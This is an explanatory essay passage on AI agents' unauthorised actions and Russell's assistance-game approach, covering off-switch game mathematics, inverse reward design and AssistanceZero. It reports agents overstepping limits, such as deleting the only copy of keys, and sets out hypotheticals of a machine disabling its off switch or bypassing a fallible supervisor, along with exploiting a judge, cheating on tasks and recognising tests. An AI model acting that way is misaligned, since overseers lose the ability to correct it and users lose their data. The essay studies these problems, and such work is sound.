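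A 2026 study gave 11 models 201 office tasks and listed in advance which changes each request allowed. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email, the agent may not comment on a related internal ticket. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent and had little relation to how often the models completed the task.

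Coding agents can do more lasting damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in about a fifth of harmless coding tasks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *VeriHarm-Bench*, where leading agents completed 95 per cent of their tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the particular harm the researchers were checking for. In one task, the user wanted a script that would add one file to another and could safely run twice. The agent made sure of this by emptying the first file.

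We can infer little about ordinary work from that 37 per cent, because Chen and colleagues adjusted each task until a weaker agent completed it and caused harm, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 such cases. The figure does show that stronger agents still cause harm in many of the same tasks.

A list of permitted changes makes it clear whether a change is a violation, but somebody has to write the list for every task, and a stray comment and a deleted database count as the same kind of violation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) brings back part of the older idea by also scoring unauthorised actions for how reversible they are, how much is at stake and how far their effects spread. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to undo. The guard might have saved the passwords, but it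 could also obstruct a user who wanted to delete something.

Researchers have begun to use penalties with these agents as well. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur. But a fixed limit on what agents may change can be too cautious. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) points out that letting each agent directly change only what its own task covers prevents harmless help between agents as well as harmful favours.

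Many of the unauthorised changes in the office tasks happened because the request was ambiguous. For example, a user asked for an email from Alice to be forwarded, but Alice had sent two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but 38.8 per cent of the time they picked one and acted. Among successful runs on the unambiguous tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes was only 4.1 per cent. A penalty for disruption can't help an agent work out which email the user meant, because forwarding either one causes the same small amount of disruption.

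## Machines that are uncertain about the objective

An agent that can't tell which of Alice's two emails to forward could ask. It has a reason to ask if its objective is to do what the user wants and it knows that it may be wrong about what that is. Russell proposes building machines on this basis instead of the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles:

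1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is people's behaviour.

Behaviour here includes speech, so the machine treats the request to deacidify the oceans as evidence about what the delegates want, along with their alarm when they hear about the catalyst. Its objective includes their wish to breathe, even though nobody has written that down.

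### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world. The model has these parts:

- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state
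- a set $\Theta$ of possible objectives, with a starting probability for each that both players know
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and the true objective $\theta$
- a discount factor $\gamma$

The person knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, but both try to maximise the same reward. Sharing a reward differs from copying the person's tastes. A robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

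Because the players share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though nobody set teaching or learning as a goal. In one example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. Suppose also that the robot assumes she is simply making what she likes best. If she makes two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

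Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward from behaviour, assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible for its own sake. It therefore does not account for demonstrations meant to teach.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of model to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or describe the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

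Suppose the person knows $U$ and chooses well. She allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. Without her, the robot can get only $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, by acting if the plan looks good on average and switching itself off if it doesn't. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

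Neither term in the last expression can be negative, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose the ocean machine has found the catalyst and assigns a 99 per cent chance that using it is worth 10 points to people and a 1 per cent chance that using it is worth −500. The machine may be quite sure that the catalyst will use up the oxygen, but it is uncertain whether people would mind.

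| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use the catalyst at once | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 | 4.9 |
| Let an informed person decide | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 | 9.9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The machine does best by asking, and it gains 5 points because the person will stop the plan in the one case in 100 where it is disastrous. Russell's coffee robot had the opposite incentive, because it lost its point if someone switched it off. The ocean machine treats being switched off by a person as information about the plan, which a power cut would not provide.

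Uncertainty about the objective makes the machine safer only if someone's answer could resolve it. If the machine had no way to ask, it would still use the catalyst, because the expected reward of 4.9 is more than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that can't learn anything more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were sure that the reward was the average of the possibilities.

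The advantage of asking also disappears when the machine is certain. If it is sure that the catalyst is worth 10 points, acting and asking are both worth 10. Any chance that the person will refuse by mistake then makes asking worse, so the machine goes ahead without asking.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth $9.9(1-e) - 5e = 9.9 - 14.9e$. This is more than 4.9 if $e$ is below about 34 per cent, so even a fairly unreliable person is worth consulting.

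Suppose the machine becomes more confident and puts the chance of disaster at only one in 10,000. It will then ask the person only if they err less than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so it will act without asking someone who is right 99 times out of 100.

A machine is sometimes right not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a machine with a wrong model of what people want could wrongly deny adults an off switch too.

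The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In their main model of human error, the person allows a plan with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta = 10$, she allows the harmless version of the plan only 73 per cent of the time but almost never allows the disastrous one. Asking is worth about 7.2, which still beats acting. This model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. The delegates might do the opposite, since a new catalyst is both the most dangerous proposal in front of them and the hardest to understand.

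*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine creates the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matches its evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that makes the machine more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has many plans to choose from. At the extreme, a machine with no information about what people want has no basis for choosing which plan to propose. An overconfident machine, however, is difficult to correct.

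### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The off-switch game assumes a machine that is already suitably uncertain about its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a machine to derive that uncertainty from the objective people give it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so her reward does not account for lava. If the robot takes the reward literally, it will drive straight into lava when it later comes to some.

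Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as an observation about the reward she intended. It assumes that she probably chose one that works well in the situations she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended and $\tilde M$ the situation she was designing for. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta V),$$

where $V$ is how good the behaviour produced by $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ is on average, judged by $w^*$. A larger $\beta$ means that she is better at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its prior, the probabilities it gave to different values of $w^*$ beforehand, to work out which intentions are likely. Since there was no lava in $\tilde M$, the same $\tilde w$ would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or didn't care. Her silence about lava therefore tells the robot nothing.

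The machine would treat the unmentioned oxygen the same way. Suppose again that a plan loses one point for each year it takes and $w$ points for each per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen it uses. Before the request, the machine gave a 90 per cent chance to $w = 0$ and a 10 per cent chance to $w = 10$. If the delegates were thinking only of lime and similar treatments, they would have made the same request for either value of $w$, so the request doesn't change the machine's probabilities. A machine that took the request literally would set $w$ to zero.

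The machine's choice depends on how it handles its uncertainty about $w$. The average value of $w$ is 1, which gives the catalyst a score of −26 and the lime −80, so a machine that acts on the average chooses the catalyst and uses up the oxygen. In the worse of the two cases the catalyst scores −251, so a machine that plans for the worst case spreads lime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, and their robot goes around the lava. The delegates could also have the machine ask them about $w$, which would avoid relying on the worst case.

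Planning for the worst has the same drawback as a heavy side-effect penalty. If the machine suspects that lime might harm some plankton that people value, it may reject the lime too and do nothing.

The method also depends on the machine correctly identifying which situations people had in mind. If it wrongly assumed that the delegates had studied the catalyst before making their request, it would infer that they would have mentioned oxygen if they cared about it, and would treat their silence as strong evidence that $w$ is zero.

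Alice doesn't have to name everything that might matter. In a harder version of the test, she never builds a lava detector, and the robot has only raw sensor readings. It still avoids the lava, because the readings are unlike anything in the situations she designed for. But this works only if the danger changes something the robot can sense. A machine with sensors only in the sea, for example, could miss a change in the air.

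### What the state of the world reveals

Shah and colleagues, whose robot broke the vase on the way to the purple door, looked for evidence in the room itself. If people have lived in a room for some time, they have already arranged it partly to suit themselves. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers what people might have been doing before the robot arrived. For each possible reward $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have ended in the present state $s_0$:

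$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across an unworn carpet. If people who didn't care about the carpet would have crossed it on half their trips, the chance that it would still be untrodden after 20 trips is about one in a million. The robot can infer that it should keep off too. With this method, the robot tries to work out what people have taken trouble to preserve, whereas an impact measure penalises change whether or not anyone cares about it. The robot can also infer which tasks people would want it to do.

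The state of the world reveals people's preferences only when different preferences would have produced a different state. In the room with the vase, walking on the carpet leaves no mark, so the robot learns little about carpets. The same is largely true of oxygen in the air. People have never had a catalyst that could remove a quarter of it, so the atmosphere would look much the same whether or not they valued oxygen. The machine would find better evidence in hospital oxygen supplies, mine ventilation shafts and oxygen masks on airliners, because people went to a lot of trouble to provide them so that they could keep breathing.

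The state can also mislead a machine about what people want. People made the sea more acidic by burning fuel, and a machine that took the present state as their choice might conclude that they were content with it. To interpret the state correctly, the machine would have to know that many of them hadn't foreseen the effect and that no single person could have prevented it. The delegates' request would help, since they asked outright for the acidity to be reduced.

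Considering every possible past is feasible in a small grid but not in most real settings. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards from the present state. Given a single state of a simulated robot that had been using a particular skill, their method reproduced the skill. These simulations are still much simpler than the ocean-deacidification case, which involves the atmosphere and everyone who breathes it.

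### A wrong prior

All these methods require somebody to choose a set of possible objectives and a probability for each. Suppose the designers allow for people caring about acidity, speed and cost, but not oxygen. The machine then assigns zero probability to people minding the loss of oxygen, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the delegates object to the catalyst, the machine has to attribute their objection to something else. It might infer that they find the catalyst too expensive and propose a cheaper one, or it might infer that they have made a mistake. In 2018 Ryan Carey made a similar criticism, giving examples in which an error in the machine's set of possible rewards removes its reason to obey a command to shut down.

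The reply is that a prior is easier to get right than a specified objective, because it only has to include the right objective as a possibility. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to oxygen mattering, and the delegates are 100 times as likely to object to the catalyst if oxygen matters than if it doesn't. One objection raises the probability to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to about 91 per cent. Building the prior from a language model's knowledge would also help, because such a prior would be very unlikely to leave oxygen out.

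This is an improvement, but part of the specification problem remains, because the designers now have to specify how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. If the machine's model of these mistakes is wrong, observing more behaviour can make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

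### A machine that has finished learning

A machine that starts out unsure of what people want will become surer as it learns, so it will have less reason to defer to them. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and later works, including *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), cite it. Little is lost if the machine has learned correctly. But people would most need the off switch if it had learned incorrectly, and it would be just as sure of itself in that case.

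The machine might disable its off switch even before it had finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. Suppose the ocean machine could also find out what people want by reading every message the delegates have ever sent. Disabling the switch, reading the messages and then deciding correctly would be worth 9.9 points, while asking a person who is wrong one time in ten would be worth only 8.4. The machine would therefore disable the switch unless doing so harmed people by more than 1.5 points. People who valued being in control would lose a good deal, but the machine would have to know that they valued it.

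In his interview with ERR, Russell argued that AI systems should be designed to always have some doubt about their goal and, where they are unsure, to consider the interests of all humanity and not just their user. People's preferences about the whole future are so complicated, and change so much, that a well-designed machine would probably always have something to learn about them.

However, permanent doubt helps only if it concerns the plan in question. A machine could stay unsure forever about how people weigh coral against fishing jobs and still be certain that they would accept the catalyst. It would then release the catalyst without checking with them, even though it would still ask about the coral.

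### When people's answers are poor guides

People can't give useful answers about plans they don't understand. If the delegates approve everything the machine proposes, asking about the catalyst is worth 4.9 points, the same as acting without them. If they sensibly refuse whatever they can't follow, asking is worth zero, and the machine does better by acting without them. In the off-switch game, the machine obeys people only when their decisions are good enough, so their caution could lead it to bypass them.

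One reply is that the machine has a strong reason to explain. An informed answer is worth 9.9 points, so the machine gains by telling the delegates about anything that might change their minds. They don't need to understand the chemistry to react to the sentence "This will use up a quarter of the oxygen in the air." This is a clear advantage over training for approval, where a machine is rewarded when people say yes and so does best to leave that sentence out. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what happens to people, so misleading them reduces its reward.

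Some plans have no single alarming fact that fits in a sentence. A change to a power grid or a body of law might do harm through thousands of small effects, and the machine may be uncertain which of them people would care about. Explaining them all also takes time. If the time people spend on each question is worth a tenth of a point to them, the machine won't ask when the expected gain from asking is smaller than that, even if it makes a million such decisions.

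When a machine serves several people, some may understand it well and answer strategically. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the total reward of many people with different preferences. A fisherman who wants the fishing ground protected could then gain by greatly exaggerating how much he would suffer if it were damaged. In one of their games, people first reveal their preferences by choosing options for themselves, and they experience the results before the robot acts. Exaggerating then means accepting a worse result for oneself, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

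### Scaling up

For years, assistance games were also too hard to solve except in toy examples. The robot has to plan for every objective the person might have, everything it might learn, and how she will respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem is exponentially easier than a general game between two cooperating players with private information, because only the objective $\theta$ is known to one player and not the other. The number of hidden situations the solver must consider is the number of states multiplied by the number of possible objectives. That number is still enormous for any realistic task, and earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

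*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, up from fewer than 20 in earlier work. The game is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person has the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and both lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly.

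An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training about where to put blocks were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded this way might prevent the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

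The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead. Working with one simulated player, it built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

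The researchers then compared it with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One learned to predict a player's next actions, much as a code-completion tool does. Another had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives results with a more realistic simulated player.

| Assistant's training | Share of house built by the assistant | Player's building actions |
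|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting the player | 2.3% | 240 |
| Predicting, then imitating an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study, 16 participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's help than when building alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

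This is good evidence that the calculations are no longer the obstacle they were, but it bears less on the other objections. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right from the start. The players could see exactly what they wanted, easily judge whether a block was in the wrong place, and undo any mistake. The comparison also did not include an assistant with full training on human ratings, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

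Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model assistant this way. Another language model would play a user whose task the assistant can't see, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help if the judge noticed. But the judge's score would be a proxy, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors instead.

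Theorists have continued to work on the model. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and the robot take turns, and the person's best action depends on what the robot currently believes as well as on what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn over many rounds, even if her private objective changes between rounds. The guarantee compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. If that fraction were 60 per cent and the best pair would have earned 1,000 points, the standard would be 600 points. An assistant could meet this standard and still make one very serious mistake if it did well enough the rest of the time.

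### Russell's position in 2026

Russell now avoids calling the goal "alignment". After OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model in autumn 2026, he told The Information that it was "about time". According to InternetUA's account of the interview, he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

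This is consistent with his proposal, because an assistance game assumes that the machine doesn't know the objective. The machine does need a good sense of what it doesn't know. That is a weaker requirement than perfect knowledge, but still a demanding one, as the wrong prior shows.

In the meantime, Russell wants governments to require certification before developers release a model, as they do for passenger aircraft. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would rather block each system until its developers have shown that it is safe. He supported the part of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he read as asking for the same thing.

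A regulator could apply certification to any model, even if nobody builds assistance games. The off-switch game suggests some tests. Inspectors could give a model a task whose best plan does harm that nobody has mentioned, and see whether it asks. They could also give it a supervisor who is often wrong, and see whether it bypasses her. They would need to test the model on many kinds of work, since o3's rate of cheating differed so much between METR's tasks. They would also have to allow for models that recognise a test.
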